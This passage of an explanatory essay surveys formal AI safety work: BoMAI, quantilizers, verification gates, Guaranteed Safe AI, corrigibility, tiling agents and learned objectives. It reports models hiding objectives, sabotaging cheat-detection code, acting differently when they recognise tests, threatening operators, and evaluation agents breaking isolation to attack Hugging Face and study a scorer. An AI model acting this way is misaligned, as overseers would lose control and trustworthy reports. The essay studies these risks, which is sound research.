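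BoMAI's prior penalises models for the memory they use to simulate what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's weight by β, a number below 1. If β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true one, because it has to simulate the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption, they proved that the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using such models permanently approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

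The assumption about memory is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This doesn't test whether a mistaken idea about a computer's memory needs more space than a correct one. The performance theorem also requires the true world and the mentor's real policy to be among those BoMAI considers, so BoMAI has to simulate the entire world and many other possible worlds. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable".

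Neither theorem gives a time by which its result will hold. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to be safe before the limit, because it should soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They acknowledge that this argument is informal.

BoMAI also has to match the mentor's reward, which may not mean doing the task well. If the operator asks for a cure and rewards a convincing answer, BoMAI is rewarded for being convincing. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They take threats more seriously, since BoMAI might demand a high reward and threaten harm outside. They answer that only the operator could carry out the threat, and the operator could choose to do nothing after leaving.

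### Errors that training leaves behind

No comparable theorem covers a trained neural network's behaviour in the world, but researchers can divide its shortfall into parts. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use a standard decomposition from statistics. With invented losses, where lower is better, it looks like this:

| | Loss in the real world |
|---|---|
| Best possible function | 0.02 |
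| Best function this network could represent | 0.03 |
| Function that fits the training data best | 0.07 |
| Function that training actually produced | 0.08 |

Each gap corresponds to one of the three conditions, described earlier, that no real training run meets. The first gap, 0.01, is the approximation error, caused by the network's limited size. The second, 0.04, is the estimation error, caused by incomplete data. The third, 0.01, is the optimisation error, caused by stopping training before it reaches the best fit. The total is 0.06.

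Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained system almost certainly falls short of its objective, however well its developers specified it. That conclusion is sound, since the total error can't be negative and is almost never zero. The optimisation error can be negative, however, although they state that none of the three errors can be. Developers often stop training early because the function that fits the training data best also fits chance patterns in it. If early stopping gave a real-world loss of 0.06, the optimisation error would be −0.01.

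The estimation error is the most dangerous for an agent because it can give the system an objective other than the intended one. Maier and colleagues cite the example of a network trained to recognise insects that learns to rely on the leaves behind them and fails when the background changes. An agent also changes the situations it will face, as a recommendation system changes its users' tastes, so old data become a worse guide.

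Maier and colleagues then argue that stronger optimisation may turn such discrepancies into failures. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much, they say, developers of general-purpose AI need to limit it. This conclusion depends on where the errors are and how hard the agent searches for actions that exploit them. The decomposition alone doesn't support it, since a non-zero error may be harmless.

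A learned reward function can have a small average error and still lead an agent to choose a bad action. Suppose developers train a reward function to imitate the true score, then have an agent maximise it. The learned function is exactly right for every action in a large set except one, which it gives a 1 when the true score is 0. That action makes up one in 10,000 of the actions in the data, so the average error is 0.0001. If the best other action scores 0.9, the agent still picks the bad one and has a regret of 0.9. This can happen even if the true score captures everything the developers value.

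The error has to be small everywhere for regret to be small. Let U be the true score, Û the learned one, a\* the best action and â the action that the agent picks. If Û is never wrong by more than ε, then

U(â) ≥ Û(â) − ε ≥ Û(a\*) − ε ≥ U(a\*) − 2ε

and regret is at most 2ε. If developers know only the average error, ε, and the rarest action has a probability of d in the data, regret can be as high as ε/d. To guarantee a regret below 0.01 when d is one in 10,000, they would need an average error below one in a million. In a realistic set of actions, such as all possible pages of text, most have a probability very close to zero, and the guarantee is worthless.

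### Sampling from ordinary actions

An agent with a partly wrong score can reduce this danger by not taking the action that scores highest. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. It sorts the actions by estimated score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, weighted by their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the highest-scoring 1 per cent of ordinary actions. A plan to reduce deaths from cancer by spreading another fatal disease might get a high score, but people would very rarely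 choose it, so the quantilizer rarely would either.

The safety guarantee follows from the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and c(a) the harm that a causes, which is never negative. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary actions. If ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most one time in ten thousand.

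The bound is as tight as it can be. Suppose a person is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 plans, and the one with the highest estimated score is a disaster. The person picks it 0.1 per cent of the time. A quantilizer picks it 1 per cent of the time with q = 0.1 and 10 per cent with q = 0.01, while a maximiser always picks it.

The derivation holds however the agent ranks the actions. An agent pursuing QACI could misjudge every score and the limit on harm would still hold, although its choices would then be no more useful than ordinary ones. By the same reasoning, if a faulty reward function has an average error of ε on actions drawn from D, its average error on the quantilizer's choices is at most ε/q.

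Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee if the builder knows only the average harm of ordinary actions. If a strategy makes some action 500 times more likely, and all the harm comes from that action, expected harm also rises 500 times. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, considers this theorem the important part of the work, since the usual training of chat models already penalises them for moving away from a base model. However, that penalty is an average. If a model's chance of a disastrous answer rises 10,000-fold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, and its other answers stay in proportion, KL divergence, the usual measure of distance, rises by only about 0.08.

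### What quantilizers give up

A quantilizer is mostly limited to things that people would occasionally do. With q = 0.01, its choices are roughly as good as the best of 100 ordinary attempts. If an ordinary person has a one in a billion chance of writing down the design for a safe and powerful AI, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten million. A smaller q makes the quantilizer more capable but less safe.

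The best value of q depends on how much harm the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this hidden harm as k, its average under ordinary actions. As long as the real value of an action is never higher than its score, the quantilizer's expected value is at least the average score of the actions it chooses from, minus k/q. With invented scores:

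| q | Average score | Guarantee if k = 0.001 | Guarantee if k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | −0.15 | −9.15 |

A builder who thought k was 0.001 would choose q = 0.01 from these values. If k were really 0.01, the guarantee would fall from 0.70 to below zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same criticism, that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open question when an agent could set such a threshold for itself.

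Carey showed that the guarantee disappears if the score can leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms. Ordinary actions might then be safe on average only because rare, very good ones offset rare, very bad ones, and the quantilizer could discard the good ones. In that case only imitating people has any guarantee. If the omitted harms have a known limit but the omitted benefits don't, either imitating or maximising has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

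Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a walking robot was scored on leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling. In all three tasks, the maximiser got a high score by exploiting the error but did badly at the real aim. The quantilizers did better, but they clearly beat simple imitation only in the walking task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

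Repeated choices weaken the protection. If a single bad decision is enough for a disaster, and its probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the risk over 1,000 independent decisions rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent, which is still close to a factor of 100. The increase can be far greater if a disaster takes several unusual steps. Suppose it takes three, and a person has a one in a thousand chance of taking each, and so a one in a billion chance of taking all three. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately could take each with a probability of one in ten, and all three with a probability of one in a thousand, which is (1/q)³, or a million, times the person's risk.

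The agent can restore the original bound by quantilizing over whole plans instead of single steps, but it then has much less room to improve on people. Over ten steps, a total factor of 100 allows an average of only about 1.6 per step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to multi-step decisions by adding an unknown penalty to the reward, and gives an algorithm for finding the policy in polynomial time. The extra computation is therefore manageable, but the method still needs a finite model of the world and a trustworthy base distribution.

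That distribution may be difficult to obtain. A very accurate model of a person might predict one action with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the model's mistakes about what people do.

Leake expects the AI's single action to be launching a better AI, and ordinary human behaviour includes few safe examples of that. *Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is rare in the base distribution. This works only if the people whose behaviour the distribution is based on would seldom build a maximiser.

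## Grounds for confidence in the agent's behaviour

A builder with the right goal and a candidate agent still needs a reason to believe the agent will pursue that goal closely enough. The reason might be a theorem about the agent's program, or about the successors it would build. But developers train most current AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so most of the evidence about them has to come from experiments and tests.

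### Why no program can check every agent

The simplest safeguard, a program that determines whether any proposed agent is safe, is impossible because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

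Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this idea to an AI that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects them. Suppose the present agent prints 0, and a change is an improvement if the new program prints 1. Someone can write a candidate, q, that runs the gate on its own code and then makes the verdict wrong:

| Gate's verdict on q | What q prints | Correct verdict |
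|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | Reject |
| Reject | 1 | Accept |

A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Every gate that always returns a verdict is therefore wrong about some candidate.

Several obvious repairs fail. Letting the gate toss coins and err at most a third of the time doesn't help, because a slower program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more probable verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. Asking for only one improvement from a list of proposals also fails, because someone can build the list around the program that searches it. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person.

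These results still allow many useful proofs. A gate can avoid every bad change by rejecting all changes, but a more useful gate accepts a change only when it comes with a valid proof of improvement, as a Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must reject infinitely many real improvements, which is tolerable if a bad change could be catastrophic.

Designers can also choose programs that are easy to prove things about. Suppose a neural network that nobody understands controls a motor. If the program's last step replaces any speed above 50 with 50, the program never requests a higher speed, whatever the network does. Steve Omohundro, who works on provably safe systems, argues in a comment on Andrew Dickson's sceptical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their own systems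 to be easy to verify.

### What a time limit restores

A gate can also check an easier property, such as whether a candidate prints 1 within T steps, by running the candidate for T steps. The trick behind q then fails because the gate takes more than T steps to run, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time. If the list of proposals is also finite, and there is a time limit for generating each one, the gate can search the whole list and find an improvement if the list contains one.

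The guarantee now covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates that raise this score while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the first agent solves all of them, but too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast and another impossible:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
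| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate approves every update, even though nobody is trying to deceive it. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally checking with one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the timing of those checks. Gating an agent that pursues QACI would be harder, because no time limit is long enough to compute the true score.

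### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof about a program's output does not establish what the output will do to people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to connect the two with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

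Suppose an AI controls the drain of a 100-litre tank and sets the valve once a minute. In the world model, at most 5 litres flow in each minute, and the fully open valve drains 8. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the AI always opens the valve fully when the tank holds more than 90 litres, the level can rise from 90 to at most 95 before the valve opens, and then it falls by at least 3 litres a minute. So the tank can't overflow in this model, however strangely the AI behaves at lower levels.

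Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The grades for world models range from having no model, through opaque simulators, to models audited by experts or derived from physics. The most ambitious specification would encode everything people might want in every context, which is close to what the first step of Leake's proposal requires. Much narrower specifications are also useful, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. Verifiers have eleven grades, and only the top three provide strong guarantees. At the lowest of these three, the verifier can quantify after a finite time how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered.

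Finding a proof is hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People could therefore let an AI they do not trust search for proofs and use the program to reject invalid ones. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training such an AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about people or the outside world. The AI's motives would not affect any property that the checker confirmed, but they could still affect everything the specification left out.

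A specification may refer to hypothetical judgements, such as how a group of wise people would assess an outcome, so a goal like Christiano's or Leake's has a suitable form. But the verifier would have to prove something useful about that judgement, and it would fail at the same point as AIXItl. For now, the method is better suited to limiting an agent than to proving that it pursues a formal goal.

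### Whether the proof applies to the world

If a storm brings 12 litres a minute into the tank, the tank overflows even though the proof is still valid. Most criticism of Guaranteed Safe AI concerns this kind of mismatch between the model and the world.

Dickson gives the example of the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that software bugs would not make the computer fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. At those rates, perfect software would still leave about 40 failures in every 100 missions.

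Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He concludes that nobody will soon prove whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful. A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make a listed pathogen. That is a fair defence of the narrow proposals, but Dalrymple and colleagues also hope to limit the risk from harmful uses of DNA more generally, and Dickson's objection still applies to that broader aim.

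*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the proposal's supporters, answers that the model need not be exact, as long as it allows for everything that can really happen. It may also allow for much more, as the robot's range of probabilities does in infra-Bayesianism. A model of the tank could allow an inflow of up to 12 litres a minute. The engineers would then need a larger valve, because they could no longer guarantee anything with the old one. Including more possibilities in the model therefore reduces the number of designs that anyone can prove safe.

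The essay also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. The verifier then only has to show that, over the next few steps, the main controller will not take the system anywhere the backup can't recover from. This works well for a tank whose inflow rises gradually, but it gives little protection if the damage is already irreversible when an error first becomes visible.

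Short proofs have another advantage. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a policy with a proof over n steps is safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, this is 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. The system could therefore run for a short period and shut down unless the verifier approves another.

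Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would prefer to spend the time examining specific threats. He is right that the difficulty moves to the world model, but this can still help, because other people can inspect an explicit model and look for what it leaves out, whereas the assumptions behind a set of tests often remain unstated.

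Harms that nobody has listed are harder to rule out. Another commenter points out that a program can come with a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, but a proof that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet would need a description of that server. An agent that is supposed to reshape the world would affect many things that its verifier had no description of.

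### How much communication alignment takes

Agreeing on a specification that covered all human values would also take a lot of information. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (Nayebi, 2025) summarises lower limits on the amount needed. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until their expectations about M objectives almost certainly agree to within a small margin.

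Even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of objectives, M, and the square of the number of agents, N. Going from 10 objectives and 3 agents to 100 objectives and 6 agents multiplies the minimum by 10 × 4 = 40. The number of agents matters less if the AIs have to agree only with people and not with one another. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the number of bits also grows with the number of distinguishable situations, D. For agents with limited computing power that learn from samples, the resources required can grow exponentially with D when rare events matter. In one of Nayebi's examples, they exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe.

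Nayebi's theorems support the claim that no feasible method can guarantee agreement for every possible set of objectives. They do not support Nayebi's stronger conclusion that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable when there are very many situations. As with Marklund and colleagues' bound, the worst cases are those in which people's wishes in one situation reveal little about their wishes in another. The limits are therefore a weaker objection to QACI than to a list of values. They are more relevant to a bounded agent that has to learn from examples what QACI's user would decide.

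Nayebi instead aims for something smaller, corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction. The agent has five separate scores, in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, preserving its off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing its task. Nayebi proved that the best policy under these scores stays corrigible over many steps, and that any successors the agent builds are corrigible too. The upper bound on the probability of failure grows only linearly with errors in learning or planning.

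A reader doubted that strict priorities would work in practice. Suppose one action has a 99.999 per cent chance of preserving the off switch and does the task well, while another has a 99.9991 per cent chance and does nothing useful. An agent with strict priorities would choose the second, so the task might never affect its choices. Nayebi answered that the safety scores test the present step, such as whether the agent has waited for approval, and need no long-range predictions. The reader accepted this description but still thought it would be hard to build an AI that was so short-sighted about safety and far-sighted about its task.

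### Proving that a successor is safe

Leake expects the AI's first action to be launching a better AI, so the first AI needs grounds for trusting the second that don't depend on predicting everything it will do. If the first could predict the second's every action, the second would hardly be more capable. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "Vingean reflection" for trusting a future agent to pursue one's goals without knowing exactly how.

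Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. Yudkowsky introduced their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents very like itself, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most obvious design does not tile.

Suppose Agent 1 reasons from a set of axioms, T, and takes an action only if T proves the action is safe. It is considering whether to build Agent 2, which thinks faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms.

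1. Agent 1 reads Agent 2's code and proves that Agent 2 will take an action only if T proves it safe.
2. To approve Agent 2, Agent 1 has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".
3. It doesn't know which actions Agent 2 will take, so it needs a general principle that whatever T proves is true.
4. Agent 1 can use this principle only if T proves it.
5. If T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, T cannot prove it.

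The last step follows from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. One instance of the principle is "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind that is strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is more general:

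if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

Agent 1 can therefore trust Agent 2's proof that an action is safe only if Agent 1 can already prove the same thing directly in T. That defeats the purpose of building an agent that can find proofs Agent 1 has not found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

Agent 1 can still approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉, so each generation has fewer axioms than the last, even though it is better at finding proofs. After ten generations, the agent uses T₀ and has no further principle to give up.

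### Ways round the Löbian obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two technical constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that avoid the loss. Each produces an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength.

Trust of this sort can also lead to what *Embedded Agency* calls the "procrastination paradox", in which agents that trust their future selves without good reason put off a task for ever. Suppose an agent has to press a button, and any day will do. Each day it concludes that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Every version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

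*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent only has to approve particular conclusions. A machine that modifies itself might similarly be allowed to rewrite only some parts of its code. This makes the problem easier, but the builder gives up an independent successor, which was part of what they wanted.

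*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of belief instead. When sentences can refer to themselves, Löb's theorem follows from three common assumptions: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple inference, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes everything it can prove. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief include these assumptions and become inconsistent. The paper presents two logics that avoid the inconsistency. A builder would also need a decision rule that uses such a logic to choose successors.

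Stuart Armstrong observed that agents that reason with probabilities might avoid the obstacle altogether, but he did not show that they would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first steps towards showing this for agents that maximise expected value. It uses versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

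An agent that relies on probability may have reason to withdraw its approval later, because new evidence can turn a good bet into a bad one, whereas a proof stays valid when axioms are added. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that the 2013 paper had no good rule for bounded agents, which can't find the best possible successor. If such an agent accepts any successor above a fixed standard, it might replace itself with a much worse one.

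Yudkowsky defended the work by arguing that a small risk in each self-modification would add up over many of them, whereas proofs have no separate risk at each step if the axioms are true. A critic in the comments replied that there were so many possible AI designs that work on one of them would probably never be relevant. Yudkowsky answered that a first formal model at least lets people state precisely what it lacks. The obstacle does not show that safe self-improvement is impossible. People rely on their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound, and the theorem is mainly a problem for agents that refuse to do so.

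### Objectives that training produces

Nobody has a comparable proof about what a large trained network pursues. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described how a network might itself learn to search for actions that serve some objective, and called such a network a "mesa-optimiser". Its learned objective can differ from the goal its developers trained it on.

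Suppose developers train a warehouse robot to put parcels on the right shelves and score it with a camera. The robot might aim to shelve the parcels correctly or to produce a good camera image. Either aim earns full marks as long as the robot can't reach the camera, so training on the score doesn't favour the first. The two aims lead to different behaviour once the robot learns to move the camera. A network might also understand that it is in training and behave well so that the algorithm does not change its objective. It would look safe until it had an opportunity to do something else.

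In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski argues that researchers have paid too much attention to particular stories about how training might produce a harmful system. Ruling out one story doesn't show that training won't produce such a system in another way. Training selects the few networks that score very well from a large space of possible networks. Some harmful networks score very well, so training might select one. Demski wants a formal theory that either blocks this argument or shows that training is very unlikely to select a harmful network.

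Preferring simple networks, which is most people's first idea, may not exclude harmful ones. A harmful network seems to need a goal and a plan in addition to its knowledge of the world, but a network that predicts text about people already has to represent goals and planning, and it can reuse those parts. It may also be possible to turn any harmless program into a treacherous one with a short piece of extra code. If that code takes 20 bits, each such variant has about a millionth of the original's weight in a universal prior, but there could be up to a million variants, with a combined weight close to the original's.

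Preferring fast programs doesn't solve the problem either, because it may not select a plain table of answers, which would have no room for scheming. A table for 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion entries, so a clever algorithm is usually smaller. A harmful program that needs a billion steps to plan its betrayal can also spread them out, doing 1,000 extra steps with each of a million decisions.

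Demski considers a method with a clearer guarantee. The developer keeps, say, 100 hypotheses that fit the data, and the system acts only when they all agree. Otherwise it asks a person. If at least one hypothesis is harmless and always right, the others can't cause a bad action, because they can only agree with it or block the action. The guarantee doesn't hold without such a hypothesis, and training the same network 100 times might produce the same mistaken objective each time. A single harmful hypothesis could also keep the system from doing anything without help.

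### Experiments on learned objectives

Researchers can study the problem by deliberately giving a model an objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a language model about supposed errors in the automatic ratings that developers use for training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than the behaviour its training rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

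This is encouraging evidence that an audit can work when the auditors can look inside the model. But the researchers had put the objective in the model themselves, and the model wasn't capable enough to do much to resist the audit.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues produced a harmful tendency less directly. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations resembling that training, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

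Training against bad behaviour can reduce it a great deal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the model often recognised that it was being tested, and the experiments showed that this recognition made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

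In July 2026, agents attended to a scorer outside a planned experiment. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) reports that a swarm of the company's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* the same month. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive appeared to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

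The agents' interest in the scorer fits the worry that training for high scores makes systems care about scoring. It doesn't show what objective they learned, because an agent with almost any aim that depended on passing the evaluation would have reason to study how it was scored.

### Testing a weaker system

Tests can find faults, but a test that finds none is often weaker evidence than it looks. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing help, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a vehicle that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result could stop applying if other drivers became more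 aggressive around such vehicles.

Tests of a weaker AI are a particularly poor guide to a stronger one. Suppose a system does harm only when it finds a way to tamper with its score. If a weak version has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a way in each test, 1,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. A stronger version with the same objective might succeed in one test in 100, or about ten times in 1,000. The weak version did well because it lacked ability, and its developers intend to make it more capable.

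Tests can also become less reliable as a system becomes more capable, because it gets better at recognising them. And people who attack a system after its release may be more skilled than the testers. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways past its safeguards within a day of its release.

The developer could test the stronger system directly, but the test itself may be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during an evaluation. The developer could instead increase the system's ability in small stages and test it at each one, which limits how much can change between tests. This helps only if the dangerous abilities arrive gradually and the system does not hide them.

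### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Developers of aircraft and nuclear power plants already have to demonstrate a high standard of safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to have to do the same. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

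The document does not make the system safer or add any evidence. Its value is that it makes developers connect their evidence to a claim, and it gives other people something specific to attack. Suppose an AI can cause a disaster only by escaping from its isolated computer and avoiding a monitor. If each safeguard fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. A reviewer might notice that the same software flaw could disable both. If that flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of existing, the total risk is

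0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

This is 11 times the original estimate. Neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own, and more tests of each one separately would not have revealed the mistake.

For an agent with a formal goal, the safety case would have to show that the agent pursues the goal its developers trained or programmed it with. If they programmed the agent by hand, they might be able to prove this. For a trained network, they could offer audits and test results, but these would cover only the system as it was when they examined it. Engineers normally revise a safety case when they change a machine. Nobody could do that for an AI that improves itself beyond human control, so its original safety case would have to cover every successor as well.

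## Whether to start from the unbounded case

Leake's plan begins with an optimiser that nobody can build and leaves the practical agent until later. Researchers could instead start with limited machines, as most AI developers do, and perhaps never describe an ideal one. The argument over the right order is older than Leake's plan, and much of it concerns MIRI, which spent years on research that assumed unlimited computing power.

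### Why start with unlimited computing power

In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky argues that anyone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less, and does not yet understand what the solution has to do. Practical details make this confusion harder to clear up. Poe, who argued that no machine could play chess, would have learned less from Deep Blue's code than from Shannon's outline of a chess program, because the code is far more complicated. A complete definition is also easier to criticise. Once Hutter had written down AIXI, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its reward, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

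MIRI used the same idea to choose its research problems. Nate Soares explained in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that its researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler. His example was a Jupiter-sized computer with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Programmers already knew, in principle, how to make such a computer win points from an indestructible box that asks questions and marks the answers. It could run a limited version of AIXI, which uses programs as theories of the box and works without examining what happens inside them. To make diamond, however, the computer has to look inside its model of the world and find the carbon atoms, even after it has started to describe matter as protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to program that, so more computing power would not have helped.

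Soares also argued that testing cannot replace this kind of understanding. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the designs in a simulation without radio waves would not have revealed this possibility.

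John Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, proposes treating any problem that computing power and data can solve as easy, because both are becoming plentiful. Similarly, someone planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles thinks about the route, not the petrol stations, because petrol stations are everywhere. Wentworth therefore assumes that an AI predicts as well as possible and asks what would still go wrong. In the comments, Donald Hobson adds that the unbounded method is often easier to find. For example, brute-force search is a simpler idea than the algorithm that trains neural networks.

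### Whether every practical solution implies an ideal one

Wentworth defends the method by pointing out that removing a constraint can't make a problem harder, since any solution to the original problem still works. A program that runs in an hour on a laptop would also run on an unlimited computer. If this always holds, anyone who can't solve the unbounded case can't solve the practical one either.

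A problem that can be solved with limited computing power can also be solved with unlimited computing power if only the solver gets the extra power and is free not to use it. This can fail when everyone gets the extra power. For example, two strangers can use public-key encryption to exchange secret messages over a tapped line, because an eavesdropper would need far too long to find the key. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every key. So this problem has a practical solution, as far as anyone knows, but no solution when everyone has unlimited computing power.

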